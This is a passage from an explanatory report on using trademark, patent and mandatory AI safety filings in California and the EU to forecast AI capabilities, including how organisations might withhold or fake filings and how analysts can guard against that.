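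A trademark application for a less predictable name could be more informative, but it still may not reveal what the product can do. OpenAI applied to register "OpenAI o1" in Jamaica in May 2024, four months before it announced its first reasoning model. Companies have often filed first in Jamaica because its register is hard to search from abroad and treaty rules then give them six months to file in other countries and keep the earlier date. Even someone who had found the application would have learned only a name and a product category, and not that the model reasoned through problems before answering, which made it important.

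### Mandatory safety reports

Lawmakers in California and the European Union designed safety reports to describe dangerous capabilities, so these reports are far more specific than the other filings. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. Under the law, these risks include a model giving expert-level help with biological weapons or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

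For a forecaster, the main weakness of the public report is that the developer can publish it on the day it releases the model, when users can begin testing the model themselves. The law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and give to the office in writing. These summaries could reveal a dangerous ability months before release, but they are confidential, so only officials can use them.

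The European system also gives regulators more information than it gives the public. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations of training compute. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice could arrive well before the model is released. However, outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, above that threshold, so a notice no longer means that a model is exceptional. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each such model, but the public may see only a summary.

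Neither system covers every developer. A Chinese military laboratory that sells nothing in California or Europe has no duty to report to either. Developers also write the reports themselves, and California lets them redact trade secrets and details that could threaten public safety. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including for false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $80 billion at the end of October, so it would earn back the maximum fine for one violation in less than seven minutes. Lawsuits from its new shareholders and damage to its reputation would probably deter it more.

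### When filers know that analysts are watching

An organisation that knows its filings are being watched can withhold them, disguise them or flood the record with misleading ones.

The simplest countermeasure is to withhold information. IPWatchdog advises companies to have a team study their patents as a foreign government might, and to consider keeping more inventions secret. Governments can use secrecy orders or close the databases that analysts rely on. Successful research can prompt such closures, which make later studies harder. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing had restricted foreign access to Chinese corporate and academic databases, partly in response to American think-tank reports that drew on such data, including some from the Georgetown centre.

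Companies also remove individual facts from their filings. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* describes an earlier draft that put the cost of SpaceX's first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX may have cut the figure from the published version to keep its costs from competitors rather than to mislead anyone, but forecasters lost a useful clue about how cheaply the company could expand.

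Disguising a filing takes more work, but a military institute could file through a university or a small company, and Chinese rules let inventors ask the patent office not to publish their names. The institute could also describe a weapon in civilian terms. A patent on a method for detecting vehicles in satellite images would read much the same whether its owner wanted to count lorries or destroy tanks. The applicant would still have to explain how the method works, but patent law doesn't require it to mention the intended target.

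A large organisation can afford to flood the patent system with applications, as SoftBank's filing drive showed, though the company apparently did not intend to deceive anyone. A government could do the same to exaggerate its progress in autonomous weapons, or to hide a few important applications among thousands of unimportant ones. It would need fewer lawyers if it used language models to draft the text. There is little public evidence that any government has done this with AI patents, and targets and subsidies explain most known surges in filings well enough.

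Even rare deception can make a surge in filings much weaker evidence. In the invented example of the research institute, a surge was five times as likely if the institute had the capability, which raised the forecast from 10% to 36%. Suppose that one in ten institutes without the capability now fakes a surge. The chance of a surge without the capability rises from 10% to 19%, so a surge is only about 2.6 times as likely with the capability as without it, and the forecast rises only to 23%. If institutes with the capability also hide half of their surges, that ratio falls to 1.3 and the forecast to 13%, while an analyst who didn't know about the deception would still forecast 36%.

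Analysts can best protect themselves against deceptive filings by looking for records that the organisation doesn't control. SpaceX and Anthropic both disclosed their computing contract, so either would have struggled to invent or hide it alone. The photographs of xAI's turbines in Memphis came from a group that wanted the company to stop using the turbines. For patents, an analyst can remove the largest filer from the data to see whether a surge in applications remains, then check whether the applicants paid to file abroad. Filing many fake applications would be much more expensive in five countries than in one. A government could still pay for it, but it would have to hire local patent attorneys in each country and answer the examiners' objections. An analyst could read much of that correspondence.
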